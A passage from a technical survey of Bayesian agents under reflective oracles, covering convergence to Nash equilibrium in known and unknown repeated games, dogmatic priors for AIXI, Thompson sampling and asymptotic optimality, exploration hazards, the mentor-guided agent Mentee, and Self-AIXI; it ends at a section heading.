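If a distribution is computable in the ordinary sense, a single machine can compute it under every reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other distribution is computable under every reflective oracle, perhaps by a different machine for each oracle.

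## Convergence to equilibrium when the game is known, and what it assumes

Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of a known repeated game approach an equilibrium if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In 2016 Leike and colleagues found the first large class of policies that can satisfy this condition, by giving every player access to the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues later proved that players with beliefs over this class meet all of Kalai and Lehrer's conditions.

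### A class that contains its own best replies

For a fixed reflective oracle, the class consists of every policy that a probabilistic program can carry out with access to that oracle. This includes programs that may not halt on some histories, because the oracle completes their action probabilities. Every computable policy is also in the class, since a program doesn't have to use the oracle.

Suppose the game is computable and a player's opponents all follow policies from the class. A program with access to the oracle can then combine the game with the opponents' policies and calculate the probability of each percept to any accuracy. The player's environment is therefore computable with the oracle. As the last section explained, an optimal policy for that environment is then computable with the oracle too, so the class contains at least one best reply to these opponents.

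If the players know each other's programs, they already reach an equilibrium, because each program contains the code of all of them and consults the oracle to calculate a best reply to the others. Leike and colleagues point out that this equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning that each policy remains a best reply even after histories that never occur in play. With a limit-computable oracle, every computable game has a limit-computable equilibrium of this kind.

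Kalai and Lehrer's players don't know each other's programs. They need a belief that covers the whole class, and the argument below requires this belief to be computable with the oracle too.

### A mixture that refers to itself

The natural belief is a mixture that gives every policy in the class a positive weight. If the weights sum to 1 and a program can compute them, the mixture belongs to the class. Benya Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor showed this in 2015 with a procedure that draws a policy according to the weights and runs it on the percepts so far. If the policy's actions differ from those in the history, the procedure starts again with a new draw. Otherwise it outputs the policy's next action.

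The procedure fails for weights based on program length, like those of AIXI. A computer can approximate such weights only from below, and they may sum to less than 1, so a draw sometimes stalls. Suppose 1/4 of the total weight is missing and the history so far has probability 1/1000 under the mixture. Each attempt then succeeds with probability 1/1000 and stalls with probability 1/4, so the program eventually outputs an action only about 0.4% of the time. The oracle could assign the other 99.6% arbitrarily, which would make the predictions worthless.

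Dividing the mixture's probability for the longer history by its probability for the shorter one fails as it did for Solomonoff's mixture, because both numbers can only be approximated from below. Wyeth and colleagues instead use a program, Q, that contains its own code and divides by the probability that its own oracle-completed version gives to the history so far. Q finds this denominator to any accuracy by binary search, querying the oracle about its own behaviour at earlier steps. Rising lower bounds on the numerator then give rising lower bounds on the quotient. Q outputs each action with the resulting probability and stalls with the remaining probability, and the oracle again completes the distribution. The completed policy is called ζ.

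A small example has two policies, "always α" with weight 1/2 and "toss a fair coin" with weight 1/4, so 1/4 of the probability is missing. We assume the oracle splits any missing probability equally between the two actions.

| | α | β | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First action, Q | 5/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| First action, ζ | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Second action after α, Q | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Second action after α, ζ | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

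For the second action, the two policies together give the history αα a weighted probability of 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16. Q divides this by 3/4, the probability that ζ gave to the first α, and gets 3/4. After completion, ζ gives αα a probability of 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/8, which is more than 9/16.

Multiplying the step-by-step probabilities cancels the denominators, so ζ also gives each history at least its total weighted probability under the policies in the class. ζ therefore dominates every policy in the class, and it belongs to the class because Q is a program that uses the oracle. When weight is missing, the oracle adds some probability of its own, so ζ isn't exactly a Bayes mixture, but Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires only dominance.

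### From the mixture to equilibrium

Suppose the players repeat a computable game in which each knows its own payoffs and sees every action, and each believes that every other player independently follows ζ. The environment each player expects is then computable with the oracle, so the class contains a policy that is Bayes-optimal for these beliefs. If every player follows such a policy, ζ dominates each player's actual policy, so all their beliefs contain a grain of truth. For example, with three players and a weight of 1/1000 in ζ on each one's policy, each player's beliefs assign the actual course of play at least a millionth of its true probability.

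Kalai and Lehrer's theorem now applies, so for every ε > 0, play almost surely comes close to the play of an ε-Nash equilibrium. The players may differ in their payoffs and patience. They could also have different prior weights, since the proof only needs each player's mixture to dominate the class and belong to it.

None of these players tries to play an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of a Bayesian playing rock-paper-scissors against someone who has usually chosen rock. The Bayesian may well choose paper, although the equilibrium is to choose at random. Such opportunities to exploit an opponent disappear as both players learn to predict each other. In matching pennies, very impatient players end up showing each side about half the time.

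The guarantee depends on which optimal policies the players use. A player that always chooses α in an exact tie is also Bayes-optimal, but a machine with the oracle cannot in general carry out this rule, so the other players' beliefs might contain no grain of truth. The theorem also has the same limits as Kalai and Lehrer's result. It doesn't specify how long convergence takes, and play may keep moving from one approximate equilibrium to another. Kalai and Lehrer's conditions also don't ensure that play approaches an exact equilibrium, and in some examples it never does.

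Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that convergence in known games follows immediately from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues object that the 2016 paper neither proved this nor constructed the class of policies it requires. The 2016 paper used a class of environments, and a mixture over environments is a single belief about everything an agent faces, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players need a separate belief about each opponent's policy. The paper concentrated on unknown games, where its agents are not Bayes-optimal because they use Thompson sampling, which acts on one randomly drawn hypothesis at a time.

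The later paper also covers players who have different sets of actions. Wyeth and colleagues use one oracle for all players, which keeps track of which set an output should come from. Giving each player its own oracle would not work, because each oracle would have to answer questions about machines that use the others.

### Why Nachbar's theorem does not apply

Nachbar proved that in games like matching pennies, no class of policies can be learnable, cautious, symmetric, pure and consistent at once. The class built with a reflective oracle is learnable because ζ dominates it, and consistent because it contains Bayes-optimal policies. It is also cautious and symmetric, since relabelling a program's output gives another program. It therefore cannot be pure. Purity requires that for every randomising policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions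 the randomising one might take.

Wyeth and colleagues' policy that diagonalises against every deterministic policy, mentioned in the last section, has no such counterpart. Call it D. In round t, it asks the oracle whether the tth program on a list of all programs would show α with probability greater than 1/2, and shows β if the answer is yes and α if it is no. The list might begin like this:

| Round | Program with this number | Its probability of α | D shows |
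|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always show α | 1 | β |
| 2 | Copy the opponent's last action, which was β | 0 | α |
| 3 | Show α with probability 0.7 | 0.7 | β |
| 4 | D itself | 1/2 | α or β at random |

Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, and in the round matching its number it takes an action that D gives probability zero, so it can't be D's counterpart. One could define a deterministic counterpart that follows D and chooses α whenever D might take either action, but no machine with this oracle can carry out that policy.

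Nachbar's proof relied on an "evil twin" that shows the opposite side from an agent in every round. The class still contains a program that runs agent 1's program and reverses its output. Whenever agent 1 clearly prefers one side, the twin makes the same oracle call, gets the same answer and wins. But agent 1 assigns the twin some probability, so it learns to predict these losses. If it is impatient, it then stops preferring the losing side. Eventually it is indifferent between the two sides, and the oracle's answer is random. The twin's call returns an independent random answer, which gives no information about what agent 1 will do.

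Nachbar defends purity by arguing that a randomising policy is a deterministic pattern with coin tosses added. This is a weaker reason to keep purity here, because the randomness comes from questions that have no consistent definite answer, and removing it would take more computing power than the players have. Giving up purity also works in matching pennies, where Norman's weaker form of learnability runs into the same obstacle as Nachbar's original.

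### Payoffs drawn from a continuous range

Foster and Young added small random errors to the payoffs, drawn from a continuous distribution, and showed that exact optimisers then fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable. With any given oracle, programs can compute only countably many numbers, so payoffs drawn from a continuous range are almost surely not among them. The convergence theorem does not cover games with such payoffs, so the two results do not contradict each other.

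This doesn't help players who really have such payoffs. If the oracle is fixed before the draw, ζ's forecasts after each possible history are fixed too, and Foster and Young's argument about exact indifference still applies.

If the players round each payoff to the nearest millionth, the rounded game is computable and the convergence theorem applies to it. An ε-Nash equilibrium of the rounded game is also an approximate equilibrium of the true game, in which a player can gain at most ε plus one millionth by deviating. These players are only approximately optimal for their true payoffs, so Foster and Young's theorem does not cover them.

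Players who optimise exactly would need an oracle chosen after the payoffs are fixed. If a machine runs forever, a reflective oracle may complete its output in any way. So if a payoff is 0.9713…, with infinitely many unpredictable digits, the oracle can complete such a machine so that it outputs 1 with exactly this probability. Any program that can call the oracle can then recover the digits by binary search. Matching pennies has eight payoffs, four for each player, so eight such machines are enough. Because these machines never call the oracle, a construction by Wyeth and colleagues extends the eight completions to a full reflective oracle. With this oracle, the perturbed game is computable, and the steps of the convergence proof hold for players who optimise exactly.

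Foster and Young's theorem still holds, because it assumes that an agent's forecasts don't depend on its opponent's payoffs. Here both players' forecasts come from an oracle that encodes both players' payoffs. A forecast can therefore equal the critical value, even when that value depends on payoffs that only the other player knows. A program could even learn the opponent's payoffs by querying the oracle about the right machines. With probability 1, the oracle is also no longer limit-computable, because only countably many numbers are limit-computable and the random payoffs will not be among them.

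For computable payoffs, by contrast, the oracle can be fixed in advance. Wyeth and colleagues note that ζ includes many programs that sometimes stall. How the oracle completes these programs affects the actions' exact values, so it can make two actions exactly equal in value.

### One oracle for all players

If two players use different oracles, one player's policy may lie outside the class that the other's beliefs cover. Computable policies belong to the class under every reflective oracle, so if one player follows a computable policy, the other will still learn to predict it. But Bayes-optimal policies are generally not computable, and the convergence theorem does not apply to players whose oracles differ.

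Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, but this doesn't help much. The search described in the last section can converge to different oracles depending on the order in which it lists the questions and tries the options. Players who each wrote their own search program might approximate different oracles, so they would have to agree on the program too.

The Alignment Forum post *infra bayesian haggling* objects that the solution arbitrarily picks one fixed point from an enormous number and requires every agent to pick the same one. Choosing a shared oracle in effect fixes an equilibrium for every game before anyone plays. In the coordination game from the last section, for example, the choice of oracle alone determines which equilibrium the players reach.

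This objection is strongest for players who know each other's programs, since the oracle then determines what they do from the first round. It is weaker for players who have to learn, because they cannot find out from the oracle which program an opponent is running, and with different priors they may reach different equilibria under the same oracle. Still, Nachbar asked how independent players could come to hold compatible beliefs, and much of the compatibility here comes from the oracle they share from the start.

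Wyeth and colleagues also call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to see how to justify it. In its favor, they say that real agents have limited and roughly comparable computing power, so any chain of mutual simulation has to end somewhere, and a reflective oracle is one possible model of how it ends. They also speculate that a shared oracle might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. An agent that only predicts itself avoids the difficulty, because it can use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and about its environment.

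It is an open question how special reflective oracles are among the possible solutions. Meulemans and colleagues propose another construction, the reflective universal inductor, which they say also solves the problem. The choice of oracle would matter much less if, for some natural family of oracles, any agent computable with one was at least approximately computable with all the others.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of an opponent

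Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy helped develop, drops the requirement that one of the agent's hypotheses describe its opponent completely. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. It might specify only that the opponent never defects twice in a row, so a simple agent can hold a true hypothesis about a far more complex opponent. The agent evaluates a policy by the worst outcome the hypothesis allows.

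*infra bayesian haggling* applies this idea of Kosoy's to known repeated games. Each agent has a finite set of hypotheses, each with finitely many states. In each state, a hypothesis specifies which actions by the others are possible, but not how probable they are. The agent starts with hypotheses under which it would get a high reward, and acts optimally for the one it currently holds. When play contradicts that hypothesis, the agent moves on to another. One hypothesis allows anything to happen, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses.

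In the prisoner's dilemma with the earlier rewards, one hypothesis an agent could hold is "once I have cooperated twice in a row, the other player cooperates as long as I keep cooperating". This is true of tit-for-tat and many more complicated policies. A very patient agent that relies on it can cooperate throughout and expect an average reward close to 0.6, whatever happens in the first two rounds.

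The post proves that such guarantees also hold for an agent that does not know which hypothesis is true. If the opponents' behaviour satisfies some hypothesis in the agent's set, then in the limit of increasing patience, the agent's reward is at least what that hypothesis guarantees. In a further result, the set of hypotheses grows with the agent's patience, so that each hypothesis of this type is eventually included. The agent does not need a shared oracle or a prior that matches anyone else's.

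These proofs assume that the agent can always get back to a hypothesis's starting state. Otherwise, testing one hypothesis could permanently prevent the agent from doing well under another. The assumption excludes opponents who never forgive, such as those in Kalai and Lehrer's example of the prisoner's dilemma. The guarantee can also be weak. If the opponent satisfies only the hypothesis that anything can happen, the agent is guaranteed only its pure-action maxmin, the most it can secure with a fixed action, which is 0 in matching pennies. The model doesn't yet cover games in which equilibrium requires randomising, because it has no probabilistic hypotheses or randomising policies.

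What happens when several such agents meet is still conjecture. In the prisoner's dilemma, both would start by defecting, hoping the other will put up with it. As play refutes their most ambitious hypotheses, they would lower their demands until they are compatible. The post calls this haggling. Many of the hypotheses involve a "password", a sequence of actions after which the other player is supposed to cooperate. If both agents happen to finish their passwords at the same time, each sees its hypothesis confirmed and they continue to cooperate.

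The post conjectures that two-player games usually end close to a Pareto-efficient outcome, one that no player could improve on without making another worse off. This would be a stronger result than Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, since permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But the conjecture also allows an outcome in which one agent gets only what it can secure for itself and the other plays a best response. An agent might end up with only that much if it has far fewer ambitious hypotheses than its opponent and lowers its demands too quickly. The argument also requires all the agents to use the same type of learning algorithm. In a review accompanying the post, the person who guided the work describes the argument as informal and says that "there is not even a rigorous conjecture at present".

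## Why Bayesian agents can fail when the game is unknown

In a known game, players only have to learn how the others play. Suppose instead that an agent starts knowing nothing about the game, not even that it has other players. Its beliefs can still contain a grain of truth if it uses a mixture over all environments that a program with a shared reflective oracle can compute, because this class includes every computable game combined with opponents who use the same oracle. Leike and colleagues showed in 2016 that Bayes-optimal agents with such beliefs can still play badly forever.

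Bayesian agents learn to predict the path of play but can be wrong about actions they never take. In a known game, they can be wrong only about how the other players would respond. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem holds despite these mistakes because play looks the same as in an equilibrium where the players really would respond that way. An agent that doesn't know the rules can expect consequences that no response by the other players could cause, and then this argument fails.

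### How to build a dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs priors that make AIXI follow almost any policy by making it expect punishment for deviating. The construction starts from any computable policy π and any mixture ξ over AIXI's class of environments. It adds a punishing environment that produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from π. This environment is also in AIXI's class, because ξ is in the class and a program can check whether the agent has followed π.

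The dogmatic prior gives the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. (The weights sum to less than 1, but only their ratio matters.) While the agent follows π, both hypotheses give every percept the same probability, so no evidence can shift weight from one to the other. With ε = 0.1, the agent's probability for the punishing environment stays at 10/11. The agent can therefore expect at most 1/11, or about 0.09, from deviating, even if the reward under ξ would then be 1 forever. If it expects more than 0.1 from following π, it keeps following π. In general, deviating is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

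Every environment in the class keeps a positive weight under the prior, so the agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth and its predictions along the path of play become accurate. The agent abandons π only if it comes to expect almost no reward from it.

In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. It can also keep AIXI at a poor slot machine whose rewards are just high enough to keep it from switching. In his thesis, Leike extends the construction to classes of environments that do not contain their own mixture. He pairs each environment with a punishing copy and gives the copy much more weight.

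It is hard to say what is wrong with a dogmatic prior, even though nobody would choose one on purpose. AIXI's prior depends on the universal machine that runs the programs. For pure prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters, since a different one adds at most a constant number of errors. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. They consider the machines behind dogmatic priors unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural machine. Short translations between machines do not prevent the problem either, because with ε = 1/1000, a program for the original machine needs only about 10 extra bits to run on the dogmatic one.

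Leike and Hutter also build a prior under which every policy is optimal for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The machine that defines this prior reads the first m bits of each program as a code that scrambles the agent's actions before the environment receives them. The agent doesn't know the code and considers all codes equally likely, so it expects the same reward from every action.

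These results undermine earlier claims that AIXI is optimal. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. If one policy outperforms another in some environment, there is also a computable environment that leads both to the first point where their actions differ, then gives a reward of 1 at every later step for the second policy's action and 0 for the first's.

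### Matching pennies with dogmatic agents

The class of environments computable with a reflective oracle contains its own mixture, so the same construction of a dogmatic prior works there. Leike and colleagues apply it to matching pennies. Agent 1 has a dogmatic prior for repeating α, α, β, and agent 2 has one for always showing α. Neither knows that it is playing matching pennies or that it has an opponent.

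The sides match in two rounds out of three, so agent 1 earns an average of 2/3 and agent 2 an average of 1/3. With a discount factor of 0.9, agent 1's value varies between about 0.63 and 0.70 over the cycle, and agent 2's between about 0.30 and 0.37. The values the agents expect converge to these and are positive in every earlier round, so some positive ε lies below all of them. If ε = 0.1 is small enough, agent 2 expects roughly a third from showing α and at most 1/11 from showing β, so it shows α.

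Each agent predicts the next round almost perfectly, yet neither plays a best response. As long as the other kept to its pattern, agent 1 could win every round by always showing α, and agent 2 could do so by repeating β, β, α, but neither ever tries. The gains might not last, because an agent that lost every round would eventually expect so little from its pattern that it might abandon it.

If agent 2 had known the game, it could have tossed a coin and would not have settled for a third. Without that knowledge, its expectation that showing β will turn out badly is consistent with everything it observes. Leike and colleagues conclude that no meaningful convergence theorem holds for Bayesian agents in unknown games without restrictions on their priors.

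### Bayesian agents that stop exploring

An agent can stop exploring without having a strange prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives a simple example. Action α always gives a reward of 1/2. Action β either always gives 0, or gives 0 before some step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the first case and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each i in the second, so it initially assigns probability 1/4 to β giving 1 from step 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

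At step 0, it is worth trying β. If the agent tries β once and returns to α when it fails, it expects 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 from always taking α. Now suppose it tries β at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that β will ever pay is then 1/103. Trying β again is worth at most

102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455,

even if the agent waits for a long time first. It will therefore never try β again. The same calculation shows that one failure at step 9 or later is enough to stop it.

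A Bayes-optimal agent therefore makes only finitely many attempts unless one succeeds. If β starts to give a reward after the last attempt, the agent receives 1/2 forever when it could have received 1. This happens even though its prior gave this environment a positive probability and each of its decisions was optimal given its beliefs.

Meulemans and colleagues recall that researchers had conjectured that AIXI would almost surely converge to optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in papers published in 2010 and 2013. AIXI is not even weakly asymptotically optimal, which would only require its performance to approach the optimum on average over time. Leike and Hutter attribute this failure to discounting, because an agent that values early rewards has to start exploiting what it knows before it has explored enough to correct its prior.

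Irreversible mistakes make exploration even less attractive. If an untried action might lead to a trap, a situation with low rewards and no way out, the agent may have good reason never to try it. A dogmatic prior makes every deviation from one policy look like a trap. The problem disappears in Markov decision processes where the agent can get back from any state, provided its effective horizon grows without limit. Because no mistake is permanent in these environments, a patient agent can keep exploring, and Bayes-optimal policies are strongly asymptotically optimal.

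### How much exploration is enough

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined strong and weak asymptotic optimality and proved that no agent can achieve the strong version. Some agents achieve the weak version, depending on how they discount. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) point out in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the impossibility proof covers only deterministic policies.

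The example with α and β shows why randomness matters. Suppose that β never gives a reward, and compare three rules for trying it. Under each rule, the agent switches to β permanently if it ever receives a reward of 1.

| When the agent tries β | Gap to the optimal value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never again after step 100 | Zero after step 100 | Fails if β starts to pay later |
| At steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | At least 0.05 at each attempt | Weakly optimal |
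| At step t with probability 1/t | At most 0.5/t | Strongly optimal |

A deterministic agent has to keep trying β forever, because otherwise it fails in some other environment of the class. Each attempt puts its value at least 0.05 below the optimum, so the gap never converges to zero. A randomising agent can make infinitely many attempts while the probability of an attempt at any one step shrinks to zero. Because its value is an average over its own random choices, the gap can then shrink to zero as well.

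Such simple schedules do not work in every computable environment. If β has an effect only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that explores with probability 1/t may miss all of them. Other discoveries require a long sequence of unusual actions. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, therefore explores in bursts whenever it expects to learn enough from them. With a suitable prior, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the bursts become rarer. BayesExp is weakly optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than the number of steps it has taken.

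*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces Inq, an agent that explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon stays bounded, as it does under geometric discounting. The paper tentatively suggests that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be, because the horizon may grow faster than the agent can learn about the distant future.

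Inq is not computable. By the diagonal argument, no computable agent could replace it, because a computable environment could simulate the agent and reward whichever action the agent is less likely to take.

### Thompson sampling

In 1933, the statistician William Thompson proposed a simpler way to explore when choosing between two treatments of unknown quality. The version for general environments works as follows.

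1. Draw one environment at random from the posterior, so that a hypothesis with a probability of 1% has a 1% chance of selection.
2. Follow a policy that is optimal for this environment, for one effective horizon.
3. Update the posterior on everything seen so far and return to step 1.

The tolerance that sets the effective horizon must shrink to zero over time. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.01, each stretch lasts 44 steps.

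In the example with α and β, a failure at step 100 leaves a probability of 1/103 that β will ever yield a reward. The Bayes-optimal agent never acts on this possibility. If the agent instead uses Thompson sampling and keeps getting only α's reward, its chance of drawing a hypothesis that recommends β soon comes close to 1/103 per stretch, so it will eventually try β again. If β then yields a reward, the agent takes β from then on. If β fails again, the remaining probability is even smaller, and the next attempt will probably take longer to come.

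Thompson sampling also overcomes a dogmatic prior. If agent 2 in matching pennies has the earlier prior with ε = 0.1, it draws the punishing environment in about ten of every eleven stretches and shows α throughout each one. In the other stretches it draws a different hypothesis, under which the optimal action may be to show β. A single win after the agent shows β refutes the punishing environment, which predicted a reward of 0 forever.

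Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean (the expected gap to the optimal value tends to zero) in any countable class that contains the true environment μ. The proof first shows that hypotheses that keep their weight must eventually agree with μ about the consequences of the agent's actual behaviour. Every Bayesian agent learns this much, but a Thompson sampler's behaviour includes some chance of following the optimal policy for each of these hypotheses.

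Suppose hypothesis ρ keeps a posterior probability of at least 0.1. The agent then has at least a 1% chance of drawing ρ twice in a row, and two stretches are long enough to cover the effective horizon from any point in the first. If ρ and μ gave probabilities that differed by 0.2 for some consequence of ρ's optimal policy, they would differ by at least 0.002 about the consequences of what the agent does. Since their disagreement about what the agent does vanishes over time, their disagreement about ρ's optimal policy must vanish too. The same holds for μ's optimal policy, because the posterior probability of μ almost surely does not tend to zero.

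Now write π_μ and π_ρ for the optimal policies in the two environments. After enough time,

V(π_μ, μ) ≈ V(π_μ, ρ) ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) ≈ V(π_ρ, μ).

The two approximations hold because ρ and μ agree about both policies, and the inequality holds because π_ρ is optimal in ρ. So even if the agent draws the wrong environment, the policy it follows is nearly optimal in the true one. A hypothesis that predicted more reward than is achievable in μ would lose its weight once the agent had drawn it and tested the prediction.

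### Convergence in unknown games

This theorem applies to several agents only if each agent's subjective environment belongs to the class that agent samples from. Reflective oracles make this possible. Wyeth and colleagues show that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out Thompson sampling over all environments computable with the same oracle. If all the players do this in a computable game, each faces an environment in the class.

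So for every ε > 0 and every player, the probability that the player's policy is an ε-best response tends to 1. For example, once a player's expected gap has fallen to 0.0001, there is at most a 1% chance that its actual gap is 0.01 or more. If three players have reached this point, they are in a 0.01-Nash equilibrium with probability at least 97%.

The game need not have repeated rounds, and the players need not see one another's actions or know how many others there are. Their beliefs can also allow for opponents who collude, because the players never have to treat their opponents as independent. If the oracle is limit-computable, so are the policies. The result holds for Thompson sampling and for any other policies that a program with the oracle can carry out, provided they are asymptotically optimal in mean in this class.

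The diagonal environment that defeats every computable agent does not refute this result, because the oracle can answer the environment's question at random when both actions are equally likely.

The prior's weights must sum to 1, and a program must be able to calculate each of them to any accuracy. Kalai and Lehrer's players did not need this condition. Giving the nth program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ satisfies it. If the weights sum to less than 1, as in AIXI's prior, an attempt to draw an environment might never finish. In known games the oracle could make up for the missing weight, but a Thompson sampler needs the individual weights, and Wyeth and colleagues note that these might no longer sum to 1 if the oracle completed each one separately.

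### What the theorem does not promise

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Leike, Lattimore and colleagues think none is likely to exist for such large classes. Learning can also mean giving up a lot of reward. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.99, exactly one of a thousand others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent stays with the first machine and gives up 0.01 per play. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 of the others on average before it finds the best one.

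Serious mistakes may also continue forever, as long as their probability tends to zero. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues describe an environment where an agent earns 1/2 at each step while it stays in its usual state. From some unknown time on, leaving that state might open a path to higher rewards. Testing this takes two steps, and a Thompson sampler that has taken the first is committed to the second, even if turning back would be better. With a discount factor of 0.9, its value at that point is at least 0.045 below the optimum. If the path never opens, this happens infinitely often with probability 1, so Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal.

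These players also do not learn to play well after histories that never occur, unlike players who know each other's programs. Leike and colleagues consider this weaker result unavoidable in unknown games, because agents cannot learn about parts of the game they never reach.

Finally, asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with the best policy from its present position. An agent that destroys itself in its first step, then receives a reward of 0 whatever it does, is asymptotically optimal. Regret is stricter because it counts all the reward an agent has lost compared with the best policy from the start. In general environments, no agent can keep its regret low. Suppose one first action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other leads to 0. An agent that doesn't know which is which will sometimes choose wrongly, and its regret will then grow by 1 at every step.

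Leike, Lattimore and colleagues prove that if the environment is recoverable, regret grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step tends to zero. In a recoverable environment, an agent that behaves badly up to time t and then switches to the optimal policy has almost the same value as one that has always followed it, and the difference vanishes as t grows. The proof also requires that the agent's discount weights decline steadily and that its horizon grow more slowly than its age.

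Geometric discounting meets the conditions on the agent but makes recoverability very demanding, because an agent whose horizon never grows needs the environment to let it recover ever faster. A discount weight of e^(−√t)/√t gives the agent more time, since its horizon grows roughly with the square root of its age. At step 10,000, with a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is about 940 steps. But if the agent defects against a prisoner's dilemma opponent who never forgives a defection, it cannot recover, however long its horizon.

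### The danger of trying everything

Such an opponent shows how asymptotic optimality can harm an agent. Suppose an agent plays the earlier prisoner's dilemma against π∞, which cooperates until the agent defects and then defects forever. A second environment behaves the same way until the agent's first defection, but then gives the agent a reward of 1 forever. The agent cannot tell the two apart as long as it cooperates.

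If the agent had a positive chance of cooperating forever, it could earn 0.6 a round forever in the second environment, although 1 was available. An asymptotically optimal agent cannot do this, so it must defect at some point with probability 1. This means it must also defect against π∞, which then never cooperates again. From then on the agent can earn at most 0.2 a round, and defecting is a best response. Thompson samplers can therefore converge to an equilibrium that is much worse than the cooperation they started with.

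Cohen and colleagues use the same idea to prove a general theorem. They assume that the agent's value does not approach its maximum of 1 (the No Heaven assumption), because an agent that knew it would receive nearly maximal rewards forever could stop exploring. Under this assumption, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable course of action, for any number of steps, infinitely often in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.

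Suppose that the agent keeps encountering recognisable situations where some fixed course of action would cause a particular event, such as the agent's destruction, with a probability of at least 1%. The agent keeps trying that course of action, and after 500 separate attempts the chance that it has avoided the event is below 0.7%. So with probability 1, either the event happens or such opportunities eventually stop arising. If the event is the agent's destruction, Cohen and colleagues say that the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated, since a real-world agent that can no longer find any way to destroy itself has probably lost most of its other abilities. They prove a similar result for weakly optimal agents, which covers opportunities that arise in at least some fixed fraction of all steps. They add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all explore in this way even without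 the No Heaven assumption.

The theorem gives no time by which the event must happen, so an agent could do well for a very long time first. It also assumes that the agent must be optimal in every computable environment, including those where the thousandth attempt at a disastrous-looking action brings a reward of 1 forever after. An agent that could rule out such environments in advance would not have to test them. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk is not worth taking, although this is why it is not asymptotically optimal.

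They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a human. Mentee normally takes the action that is best under its Bayesian beliefs, but it sometimes lets the mentor choose instead. The probability of this is higher when Mentee expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's behavior. If its priors have finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so it defers to the mentor less and less often.

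Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's performance in the limit at least matches the mentor's and that its probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. The proof requires a bounded effective horizon and a prior that gives the mentor's true policy some weight. The mentor does not have to be an expert. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

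Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it may never discover an opportunity that the mentor would not have tried. Vanessa Kosoy earlier proved a stronger guarantee for a narrower setting, where the environment has finitely many fully observable states and the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. Her agent takes an action in a state only after seeing the mentor take it there, and its total regret stays finite. In games, matching a mentor is a weaker guarantee than playing a best response, so a group of Mentees need not reach an equilibrium.

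## Agents that predict their own actions

The value of an action often depends on what the agent will do afterwards. AIXI works this out by searching through all possible futures, and it repeats this enormous search after every new percept. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduces Self-AIXI, which avoids the search by learning to predict its own later actions. Game-playing programs such as MuZero already do something similar by learning to predict the moves that their own search will pick.

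### One step of choice, then the self-model

Like AIXI, Self-AIXI has a mixture ξ over environments. It also has a self-model ζ, which is a mixture over policies. The weight of a policy in ζ is the agent's probability that it is following that policy. The agent updates ξ on its percepts and ζ on its actions.

Let V(ζ, ξ | ha) be the value the agent expects if it takes action a after history h and then behaves as ζ predicts. With a discount factor γ,

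V(ζ, ξ | ha) = Σₑ ξ(e | ha) · [(1 − γ)r + γV(ζ, ξ | hae)],

where the sum runs over the possible percepts e, and r is the reward in e. Self-AIXI takes the action for which this value is highest. AIXI takes the action with the highest V*(ξ | ha), which assumes optimal actions from then on.

Self-AIXI therefore improves on its predicted behaviour only at the current step. But the improved action becomes part of the history, and ζ learns from it. Once ζ has learned to predict actions chosen with one step of lookahead, choosing the best action given ζ's predictions amounts to looking two steps ahead. Ideally, this continues until the agent acts as if it had planned the whole future.

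### Putting the policy in its own class

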